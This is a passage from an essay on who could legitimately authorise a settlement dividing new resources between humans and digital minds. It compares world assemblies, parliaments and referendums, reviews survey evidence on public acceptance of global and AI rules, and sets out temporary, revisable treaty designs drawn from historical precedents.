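The change took more than half a century, in a region of democracies that wanted closer ties, and governments had to agree to each major new power by treaty. The Parliament still cannot amend those treaties itself, because every member state must ratify changes. A permanent division of resources would be more like a treaty change than an ordinary law, so even a world parliament as strong as today's European Parliament would probably lack the power to adopt the example settlement.

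Turnout in European Parliament elections fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, even as the Parliament grew stronger. Only 13% of Slovak voters took part in 2014. Overall turnout then recovered to about 51% in 2019 and 2024. In 1980, the political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt called European elections "second-order" contests because many people use them to reward or punish their national government. Voters in a world election could likewise choose based on fuel prices, and the winners could then claim a mandate on digital minds that few voters had meant to give.

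### What a world referendum could ask

A referendum avoids that confusion by putting one question to everyone. It would be by far the largest vote ever held. In India's 2024 general election, 642 million of the 968 million people on the electoral roll voted over six weeks. The world has nearly six billion adults, and the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Independent observers would need access to polling stations in countries that have never allowed it.

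The question would have to be short and refer to a finished text, such as "Should humanity accept this treaty, under which humans keep 1% of new resources?" Asking people to choose among several shares is harder. Suppose 30% of voters want 1%, another 30% want 5%, and 40% want 10%. If the option with the most first choices wins, the result is 10%. But if everyone who wanted 1% would rather have had 5% than 10%, then 60% of voters preferred 5% to the winner. Voters could instead rank the options, then choose between the winning option and no settlement. New Zealand held a two-stage vote on its flag. Voters chose among five new designs in 2015, then voted in 2016 to keep the existing flag.

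A vote can't settle some matters, such as whether a particular machine is conscious, and it can't make the other side accept the result. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a bailout, and about a week later their government accepted terms at least as harsh because the country was running out of money. If digital minds or their host states could refuse to supply something humans depended on, a popular vote for a 10% share for humans might not secure that share.

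A double majority would protect small countries here too. Switzerland uses one for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, its member states. A world referendum could require two thirds of all votes, plus a majority in two thirds of the world's countries. It should also set a minimum turnout, because if half of all adults voted and two thirds of them said yes, only one adult in three would have approved giving up 99% of new resources.

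### Should everyone else defer to an assembly?

If a referendum is so difficult, a well-run assembly of 1,000 might seem a reasonable substitute. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People govern themselves only if they can come to accept the laws they must obey as reasonable, or can effectively challenge them.
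2. Other citizens do not choose the members of an assembly drawn by lot and cannot vote them out.
3. Study and discussion change the members' minds, so their conclusions may no longer match the views of the public they were drawn from.
4. If the assembly's decisions were binding, everyone else would have to obey conclusions that they might not share and had no part in reaching.
5. Such an assembly would therefore bypass the public rather than represent it.

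The 2026 food assembly illustrates the third step. Its members resembled the public at the start, so if their support for a policy then rose by 29 points, a large part of the public would presumably still reject it.

The American political scientist James Fishkin, who has organised such deliberations since the 1990s, considers them useful because of that change. In his view, a deliberating sample shows what the public would think if it had time and good information, whereas an opinion poll records what people think when they have hardly considered a subject. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020) and would let assemblies drawn by lot make laws. She and others point out that voters already defer to politicians, who resemble the public far less than a random sample does.

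The comparison with politicians is fair, but voters can remove politicians, and parties tell voters roughly what to expect. Fishkin's reply is also incomplete when an assembly is divided. If 600 of its 1,000 members accept the 1% share and 400 reject it, someone in Malawi can't tell which group she would have joined after the same weeks of study. Even if she knew she would have accepted the share, she hasn't actually done so. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same point in the 1970s when he argued that a hypothetical contract does not bind people as an actual one does.

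An informed sample of citizens can disagree with the wider electorate. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required, and in a second vote in 2009 only 39% did. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters voted in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. Irish assemblies have earned much of their reputation by preparing questions that the whole electorate then decided.

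Lafont is right about the 1% share. An assembly drawn by lot could not authorise it, because its members were never given the power to give up other people's claims, and replacing the members would not restore those claims. She would still keep such assemblies, which she thinks can alert the public to neglected problems, challenge a majority's decision and show where public opinion differs from considered opinion. In each case, other citizens still have to be persuaded.

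There is also a case for letting an assembly stop a settlement. If it wrongly sent back the 1% share, governments could improve the text and try again, but if it wrongly approved the share, people might permanently lose their claims. An assembly could therefore have the right to delay ratification for a year and demand a public reply to its objections. It should not have the same power over an emergency cap on digital minds, since a year's delay could defeat the cap's purpose.

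### The example settlement and the six tests

The table assumes that each body tries to approve the example settlement on its own.

| Test | Global citizens' assembly | Elected world parliament | World referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Nobody chose the members to decide for others. | Voters choose the members, but only a treaty could give them power over humanity's share. | Voters approve this particular text, wherever the vote is free. |
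| Representation | Members resemble humanity in age, gender and education. Most small states have no member. | Every state can have a seat, but most people live where rulers can control the election. | Every adult can have a vote. Children and people not yet born have none. |
| Accountability | Members go home afterwards, and nobody can vote them out. | Voters can remove members but may vote on other issues. | No official can be blamed for the result, though a misleading question may have shaped it. |
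| Competence | Members study for weeks, but organisers choose their experts. | Committees can hold hearings for years. States still have to enforce the cap. | Voters can accept or reject a text but cannot negotiate or inspect. |
| Treatment of dissenters | A minority can publish its reasons. Outsiders have no vote. | Opponents can keep arguing, but their countries may be permanently outvoted. | A country that votes no is protected only if the rules require many separate national majorities. |
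| Revisability | A new assembly can reconsider the question but cannot repeal a treaty. | A later parliament can reopen the matter if the treaty allows it. | A second vote is slow and expensive, and someone must have the power to call it. |

Of the three, only a referendum could authorise the 1% share, and only for the people who were free to vote on it. An assembly could make that vote better informed. In Oregon, panels of about 20 randomly chosen voters have studied proposed laws for several days and written a one-page statement of the main arguments, which the state sent to every household before the vote. An assembly of 1,000 could do the same for the settlement, and members who disagreed could write a separate statement. Translators could put both into every language used on the ballot.

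An elected parliament would be more useful after the vote. Its members could question the inspectors who count digital minds, publish the host states' figures and call attention to undercounting. The European Parliament did this kind of supervisory work for decades before it could make laws, so a world parliament could start while still advisory.

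## What people say they would accept: surveys and experiments

Nobody has held a world referendum, so surveys and experiments are the closest evidence of which international bodies people would accept. They measure sociological legitimacy, the belief that a body has the right to decide.

### Confidence in existing organisations

Between 2017 and 2019, the World Values Survey asked national samples around the world how much confidence they had in six organisations, including the UN, the IMF and the WHO. The political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared the answers with those of politicians, officials, business leaders, journalists, researchers and campaigners in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. These elites generally had more confidence in international organisations than the public did. The Stanford Social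 Innovation Review quotes the researchers' warning that such differences "may present major challenges for democratic and effective international cooperation".

The people who would negotiate a settlement with digital minds come from these elites, so they may overestimate how readily the public would accept it. But the elite sample was small, with 860 people in total and fewer than 200 per country (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg 2021, *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*). The interviews also took place before the pandemic and the disputes over the WHO's new health regulations. Confidence is a loose measure of legitimacy, since someone can trust the WHO's doctors without thinking that the WHO has the right to bind her country.

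Public confidence in international organisations varies by country and organisation but shows no general long-term decline, according to Dellmuth and Tallberg's chapter *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (2023). In the same book's *Conclusion* (2023), they report that when elites publicly praise or criticise an international organisation, citizens notice and adjust their views. Host states and AI companies would have a great deal of money at stake in a vote on the example settlement, so a poll taken before the campaign would be a poor forecast of the result.

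### Fair procedure or good results?

People might accept a body because it decides fairly or because its decisions turn out well. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested both reasons in a survey experiment in four countries. They randomly gave participants different descriptions of the UN Security Council, the UN climate convention or the IMF, then compared how legitimate each group thought the organisation was. Both procedure and results affected opinions, and within each it mattered whether the organisation was democratic, whether it was expert and effective, and whether it was fair. The number of these qualities that affected opinions was highest for the IMF, lower for the Security Council and lowest for the climate convention.

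Participants reacted to short descriptions, and nobody asked them to give anything up. Still, the finding suggests that a body that decides only once would have to rely on its procedure for support at first, and could lose that support decades later if the 1% share turned out to be too small.

### Polls on global democracy

Large majorities say they would like the world to be governed more democratically. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries with over half of the world's population. The University of Oxford reports high support for a democratic world government to deal with problems such as climate change, war and poverty, in countries as different as Australia, China, Egypt, Kenya and Russia.

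In another experiment, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people in six countries to evaluate alternative designs for the UN (*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, 2022). The countries were Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to an article for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament. People widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and they wanted bodies that represent citizens more directly to control its decisions. But their preferences depended partly on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. Americans, for example, have reason to dislike votes by population, which would give the United States much less weight than it has at the IMF.

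These answers don't seem to come from anger at the present system. In *Perceptions of a global democratic deficit* (2024), Ghassim finds that most people in 17 countries do not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. Many of them probably know little about how it works, so they could be mistaken.

The questions also describe a world government that would solve problems people already worry about. Someone who wants such a government to end wars has not agreed to let it give away 99% of new resources.

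### Does support survive a price?

The best evidence that people would accept a global rule that costs them money comes from Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch's *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025). They proposed a Global Climate Scheme, which would use a worldwide price on carbon emissions to fund an equal cash transfer to everyone. Strong majorities supported it among 40,680 respondents in 20 countries. In further surveys of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain, three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it, even though they understood it would cost them money.

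Fabre and his colleagues then checked whether people meant it. One check was a list experiment, which lets people support a policy without revealing that they do. Participants see a list of policies and say only how many they support, and for half of them the list also includes the scheme. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who support it. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support to look generous. An earlier version of the paper, *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (2023), reports that majorities were also willing to sign a real petition. When people chose between political programmes, about six in ten preferred the one that included the scheme, according to *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab.

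Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds* (2025) reports that majorities also supported a world assembly on climate change. According to CNRS News, the question described a body that would draft treaties, with "every adult in the world having one vote" to elect its members. Such an assembly resembles the elected world parliament that campaigners propose, but would deal only with climate change.

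However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, and according to the World Inequality Lab paper, politicians rarely discuss such redistribution. Few of these respondents had heard an organised campaign against the scheme. In 2021, after such a campaign against a Swiss law that would have raised the price of petrol and flights to cut emissions, 51.6% of voters rejected it. Polls in the preceding weeks had shown majority support. The climate scheme in the survey would also send money to other humans, most of them poorer than the Europeans and Americans who would pay. People might be much less generous to a digital mind, particularly if they suspected the money would go to its owner.

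### International rules for AI

People are less enthusiastic about international rules for AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally, so that the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered to people's choices.

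People cared most about a proposal's aim, choosing proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They chose international rules only three points more often than national ones. Both proposals in a pair applied at the same level about 43% of the time, so the three-point gap means that people choosing between a national and an international rule took the international one only about 53% of the time. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in war than for AI at work or in policing.

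The average also obscures differences between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States are the two countries that matter most for a cap on digital minds. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, which fits the finding that views on UN reform depend on who would gain influence.

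About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results. A more serious limitation is that the proposals mentioned only an "international level". Respondents might have felt differently about the Security Council, a treaty body or a coalition led by the United States.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked more specific questions about who should run a global fund that would share out wealth from AI. It surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries through its Global Dialogues, online surveys in which participants also vote on one another's answers. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% wanted a small team of experts to run the fund at first, but 69% wanted a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide. Asked how to choose the council's members, 48% preferred selection for expertise, 34%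 elections and 11% appointment by governments.

That last figure is worrying because governments appoint the delegates to nearly every body that could adopt the example settlement. The same people had little trust in governments generally. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community, yet 67% wanted the fund to send cash straight to individuals. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to deliver them. If so, they would probably object if a settlement paid the human share to states, as the Seabed Authority might do with mining revenue.

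When asked why people should share AI's benefits, 46% of respondents chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge. That reason would support a human claim to part of what digital minds earn, but it has little bearing on who should get natural resources such as asteroids.

The participants were not a representative sample of humanity. They all had reliable internet access and signed up through a commercial survey platform, and 67% were under 35. Also, the fund would share wealth only among humans.

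### Opinion about digital minds

In other Global Dialogues, covering thousands of people in more than 70 countries, 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*. The question combined these two experiences, so the share who thought an AI was conscious may be much smaller. Views also differed widely by region. Between 93% and 100% of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19–22% in southern Europe. A world vote on the settlement would therefore include people who disagree about whether the digital minds it covers are conscious at all.

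The longest-running survey on the subject covers only the United States. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, ran its survey on AI, morality and sentience once in 2021 and twice in 2023, with 3,500 participants in all. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, 38% supported legal rights for it, and 69% supported a ban on developing it. So a majority would prefer that nobody create the minds with which humanity would have to share resources. Only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023 showed a statistically significant difference, even though ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

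AI researchers and the American public gave similar estimates of when digital minds might exist. In surveys reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), the median respondent in each group gave 2050 as the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI systems having subjective experience.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, what would happen after the first digital mind appeared. Only about 50 of them answered the questions about public opinion, which assumed that the first digital mind would be an AI system created by 2040. The median expert expected that, ten years after its creation, 60% of citizens in countries with digital minds would believe that digital minds existed, 50% would want them to have basic protection from harm, and 30% would also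 want them to have civil rights such as self-ownership.

In both the American survey and these forecasts, support for a claim falls as humans would have to give up more to meet it. Humans would give up more by granting a share of all new energy and materials than by granting basic protection, so support for a share could be lower still. However, experts' forecasts are weak evidence of what the public will think. Caviola and Saad also caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

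The experts also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds as a group could benefit or suffer. On a scale where 4 means an accurate estimate and 1 a severe underestimate, their median answer was 2. If the experts are right, a settlement could be popular with humans because humans had misjudged the interests of digital minds. Digital minds might try to correct this themselves. The experts' median estimate was a 70% chance that more than 10,000 digital minds would persistently demand civil rights, so they could influence any vote held after their creation.

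The experts expected the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, so digital minds' claims as a group could be large. The median expert thought that after ten years, only 7.5% of digital minds' total welfare would belong to individuals with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for it. That seems to reduce the pressure for a settlement, but the figure leaves out some of what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, which can have an ordinary capacity for well-being if they need few enough resources to run.

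### The experiment nobody has run

No published survey or experiment appears to cover who should decide how to divide resources between humans and digital minds. Researchers could study this with existing methods by telling participants that a particular body had approved a specific human share for a set period, then asking whether they would accept the decision and whether the body had the right to make it.

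The most useful comparison would be among people who disliked the result. Suppose researchers divided 4,000 people into four equal groups and obtained these invented results:

| Who approved the settlement | Accept it if humans keep 10% | Accept it if humans keep 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of states and two thirds of people | 70% | 45% |
| The United States and China alone | 60% | 20% |

The broader procedure raises acceptance by 10 percentage points when humans get 10% and by 25 points when they get 1%. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference larger than about four points. Such a result would suggest that a fair procedure helps people accept a disappointing outcome, and negotiators need a procedure largely for that purpose.

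Participants would still be answering questions about an imaginary treaty. Researchers could make the questions more realistic by letting people hear the opposing campaigns first and telling them what the settlement would mean for their own household. They could also ask the same people again a year later. No experiment could reproduce the experience of permanently losing a claim, and people in some autocracies might hide their real opinions.

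Even a perfectly accurate survey of what people would accept would not establish that an international body had a right to rule. If enough favourable answers created that right, a majority could never be wrong about it, and respondents would have no reason to weigh arguments before answering.

Surveys are better evidence against a mandate than for one. A government that ratifies the example settlement claims to be acting for its people. That claim would be hard to defend if most of them, after hearing both sides, kept telling independent researchers that they rejected the 1% share. Majority approval in surveys would give the government good reason to put the text to a vote.

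## Making the decision temporary and revisable

A body with a weak claim to speak for humanity can make its decision easier to accept by limiting what it decides. National governments do this when they stay on as caretakers after losing power. They pay salaries and handle emergencies, but by convention leave lasting changes to their successors. Belgium had a caretaker government for 541 days in 2010 and 2011, and it obtained parliament's approval to send fighter jets to Libya.

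An international body could limit its decision by setting an end date, scheduling a review, keeping some resources out of the division, or freezing ownership claims while the parties work out the rest.

### An end date

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began with an American majority of votes, replaced its temporary terms with permanent ones. The 1964 agreement, published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and members aimed to have a new treaty in force by 1 January 1970. They also agreed in advance that the new system had to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to contribute to general policy.

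Members missed the 1970 target for replacing the interim terms by three years. According to Forethought, they agreed on a new text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The 1970 date was only a target because Article XV kept the interim terms in force until the replacement was ready. The American negotiators of 1964 had wanted those terms to last as long as possible. Still, the United States gave up its majority, and COMSAT, the American company that managed the satellites, handed that job over to Intelsat after a transition that lasted until 1979.

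MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project copies this approach. According to Forethought, it provides for "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The 2045 date prevents anyone from postponing the deadline indefinitely by disputing AGI's arrival.

However, the draft has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline. If the old terms continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States could keep them in place, because its 52% of the equity is enough to block any amendment. If the treaty lapsed, its limits on training AI outside the project would lapse too.

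The parties can also remove an end date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. States without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make a future renewal conditional on disarmament, and received political promises in exchange.

### A scheduled review

Article 155 of the seabed treaty originally provided for a review conference that could have changed the rules for everyone. The conference would have met 15 years after commercial mining began to consider whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole and whether anyone had monopolised it. If delegates still disagreed after five years, three quarters of the parties could have adopted amendments, which would have bound every party a year after three quarters had ratified them. With today's 172 parties,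 129 could have changed the rules for the other 43.

The United States objected. In a January 1982 statement, President Reagan insisted that no amendment take effect without the approval of participating states, including, for the United States, the Senate's consent (Reagan Library, 1982). In a July statement, he called amendments without American approval "clearly incompatible with the United States approach to such treaties" (Reagan Library, 1982).

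Governments dropped the review conference in 1994. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) lets the Assembly review the system at any time, but only if the Council recommends it. Three quarters of the parties can still bind the rest by ratifying an amendment to the mining rules. But the Council must first approve the amendment by consensus, so any one of its 36 members can block it.

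The original conference's timetable was also a weakness, because it depended on when commercial mining began. If mining began in 2028, the conference would have opened in 2043 and could not have adopted amendments by majority until 2048. By then companies would have held many contracts, and Article 155 protected rights under existing contracts from any amendment.

The Convention also requires the Assembly to review the system every five years, and the 1994 changes kept that duty. The Assembly began its first full review only in 2015, 21 years after the Convention came into force. A review of the example settlement should start on a fixed calendar date, and no state that profits from the current terms should be able to block it.

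### A reserve

A reserve lets later negotiators correct a bad division without taking back resources that someone already depends on. Norway saves much of its oil and gas revenue in a national fund, which now covers about 20% of the government's budget, according to *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo. Nauru also saved part of its phosphate income, in a trust fund that held more than A$1 billion around 1990, but it lost most of the money through bad investments and overspending.

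A settlement could reserve the resources themselves rather than money, which is easier to steal or waste than an unopened mine. The seabed regime's reserved sites work this way, but the American mining applications overlap with some of them. A reserve in space would be just as vulnerable to a state outside the treaty.

Energy is harder to reserve than metal. Iron can stay in an asteroid for 20 years, but nobody can later collect the sunlight that went unused in the meantime. Someone who thinks digital minds would have excellent lives will regard this as a serious loss. In 2003, Bostrom replied to a similar worry by arguing that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. A bad division of resources is not necessarily such a catastrophe, but if it were permanent and bad enough,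 avoiding it would be well worth a 20-year delay.

### A freeze on claims

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left these disputes unsettled. Under Article IV, no party gives up a claim by joining, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a party does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens any claim. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had made no claims but reserved the right to make them, could therefore sign alongside the seven claimants.

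The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims has lasted more than 60 years, though some governments have acted as if it might end. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its Antarctic bases, where she gave birth in January 1978. The birth added nothing to Argentina's claim under the treaty, but it might strengthen that claim if the treaty collapsed.

Claims to Antarctica were also easy to freeze because nobody was making money from its minerals. When mining began to look possible in the 1980s, the parties negotiated a treaty to regulate it, then abandoned that treaty and banned mining in 1991. In 1969, the UN General Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to freeze seabed mining. Most of the industrial countries that might have mined there voted against the resolution and did not consider themselves bound by it.

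A freeze in the example settlement could prevent anyone from gaining permanent title to an asteroid by mining it, or a larger share of resources by creating more digital minds. But it would not stop them from gaining power. A state that had spent 20 years building mines in space would be in a strong position at the next negotiation, even if the treaty gave those mines no legal weight.

### Binding people not yet born

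Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to make permanent laws. He wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy its produce without using it up. Jefferson held that the dead have no rights over the earth, so each generation is as independent of the last as one nation is of another. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under 19 years. By then the majority that made a law would be gone, so he concluded that every law should expire after 19 years.

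Jefferson also considered the reply that people can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that failing to repeal a law doesn't show agreement with it, because unequal representation, factions that take over public councils, and bribery make repeal too difficult.

Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so their successors may owe something in return. The debt from the American war of independence, for example, paid for a benefit that later generations would enjoy. He feared that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry, and that people who wanted to revive the old laws would fight those who wanted new ones. He also thought that people who live under a law without repealing it have tacitly agreed to it. If tacit consent did not count, he argued, even majority rule would need everyone's fresh agreement whenever a new person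 joined society.

Madison's argument works well for ordinary laws, which a later majority can repeal. It is much weaker for the example settlement, because later humans could not change the treaty unless the states that profit from it agreed. Those later humans might well benefit from the peace and wealth the treaty brought, but someone born in 2100 could be grateful for it and still deny that anyone had been entitled to accept 1% for her.

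In the 1980s, the philosopher Derek Parfit raised a puzzle about future people's complaints against earlier decisions. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a different settlement would have led to different people being born. A woman born in 2100 can hardly say that the settlement made her worse off if she would not have existed without it. But she can still object that the people who made it lacked the authority to do so, whether or not it made her worse off. Similarly, a guardian who sells a child's inheritance without permission exceeds his powers even if the child later prospers.

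The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Yusuf and colleagues say it came out of the first worldwide debate among states about what a commitment to future generations entails. The declaration sets out principles, commitments and actions, such as considering long-term effects and using forecasting more. States also agreed to review their progress at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that opens in September 2028.

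The declaration is not a treaty. It gives future people no vote, no veto and no court where someone could sue on their behalf, and it doesn't limit how much of any resource living people may use or give away. A government could ratify the permanent version of the example settlement without breaking an enforceable promise.

National institutions have sometimes gone further. Nearly half of all written constitutions mention the long-term well-being of people not yet born, according to Yusuf and colleagues, and Wales has a commissioner who reviews whether public bodies consider it. Hungary's parliament created a similar post in 2007, but from 2012 the office lost its independence and became part of the general ombudsman's office. A guardian could argue for future people in a negotiation, but people alive at the time could always abolish the post.

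### The example settlement with a 20-year term

Suppose the negotiators rewrite the example settlement to last 20 years. Humans still receive 1% of all new energy and materials, and digital minds may use 49%. The other 50% stays in reserve, mostly as sites that nobody may open. The yearly caps on new digital minds remain, and nothing anyone does during the term creates a claim to resources afterwards.

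If 100 tonnes of metal became available each year, the 20-year total would be 2,000 tonnes. Humans would receive 20 tonnes and digital minds 980, with 1,000 left in reserve. If later negotiators decided that humans should have had 10% all along, they could give them the missing 180 tonnes from the reserve and still have 820 left. They could use the reserve to raise the human share to as much as 51%.

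The new version also commits far less of the future supply. If the supply continued at the same rate for 200 years, one 20-year term would give digital minds 4.9% of the total, compared with 99% under the permanent version.

| Test | Effect of the 20-year term and the reserve |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Better. Governments often grant mining rights for 20 or 30 years, so the decision is closer to ones they already make. They still need authority over resources that belong to no state. |
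| Representation | Better for today's children and for people born during the term who are adults at a later renewal. Taiwan, stateless people and most indigenous nations still need seats. |
| Accountability | Somewhat better. People can judge the settlement's record before anyone renews it, though the original negotiators may have retired. |
| Competence | Little change. Later negotiators will know more, but host states still gain by undercounting digital minds. |
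| Treatment of dissenters | Better. Outvoted states can try again at the renewal and keep their claims to the reserve. |
| Revisability | Much better for unallocated resources, but not for digital minds that already exist. |

Twenty years is close to Jefferson's 19, but people now live longer. At current world mortality rates, it would take roughly 35 to 40 years for half of today's adults to die. A 20-year term would still bind many people who had no say, since about two in five adults at its end would have been children or unborn when it began.

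### Would every renewal start a fight?

Madison's fear of repeated struggles applies to any temporary settlement. The European Union has such a struggle about every seven years, when all its members must agree on a long-term budget. In November 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the budget because they objected to a condition linking EU money to the rule of law. Members reached a compromise the next month. Such disputes are unpleasant, but a government that does badly in one round can expect to negotiate again in the next.

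A permanent settlement would involve only one such fight, but with much more at stake. A state that expected to lose 99% of new resources forever would have more reason to sabotage the talks than one that expected to lose that share for 20 years.

The more serious danger is that one side becomes much stronger before the renewal. If the caps held growth to 10% a year, there would be less than seven times as many digital minds after 20 years. If the number doubled every year instead, there would be about a million times as many, and humans would probably have little choice at the renewal, whatever the treaty provided. The end date therefore keeps the decision revisable only if the caps limit growth.

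The treaty also needs a rule for what happens if the parties fail to agree in time. If the old terms continued, whoever liked them would stall, and if all the terms lapsed, states that wanted unlimited copying would stall. A better rule would let existing humans and digital minds keep what they were using, but leave the reserve closed and allow new digital minds only as replacements. Host states would lose growth while they delayed, and humans would have to wait for any larger share. Countries without data centres might be content to wait, so this rule would not remove every reason to stall.

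### What an end date cannot undo

Digital minds created under a temporary treaty will still exist when it expires. Suppose there are 500 million of them by then, each running on one Nvidia H100 chip that draws up to 700 watts. They would need up to 350 gigawatts before cooling, about a tenth of the electricity the world generates today. If they had moral claims, cutting off their power might amount to mass killing, so the next negotiators would have to treat that electricity as already allocated.

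Pausing and storing the minds would be less final than deleting them, since someone could restart them later. But a mind that wanted to keep running could object to losing 20 years, and it would have good reason to distrust a promise to restart it.

A temporary ban on creating digital minds is safer than temporary permission. If a five-year ban on mass copying proves too strict, the parties can lift it and create the minds later, but if they permit mass copying for five years and regret it, they cannot return to a world without those minds. A temporary settlement should therefore allow only as many new minds as the parties would be willing to support indefinitely.

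Digital minds' protection from deletion and a guarantee that humans have enough to live on should not expire with the rest of the settlement. Otherwise each side would negotiate the renewal under a threat to its survival. To pay for the minds' protection, the treaty could adapt Shulman and Bostrom's idea of a bond for a child's upkeep. Anyone who wanted to create a digital mind would first have to set aside enough money to keep it running after the term ended.
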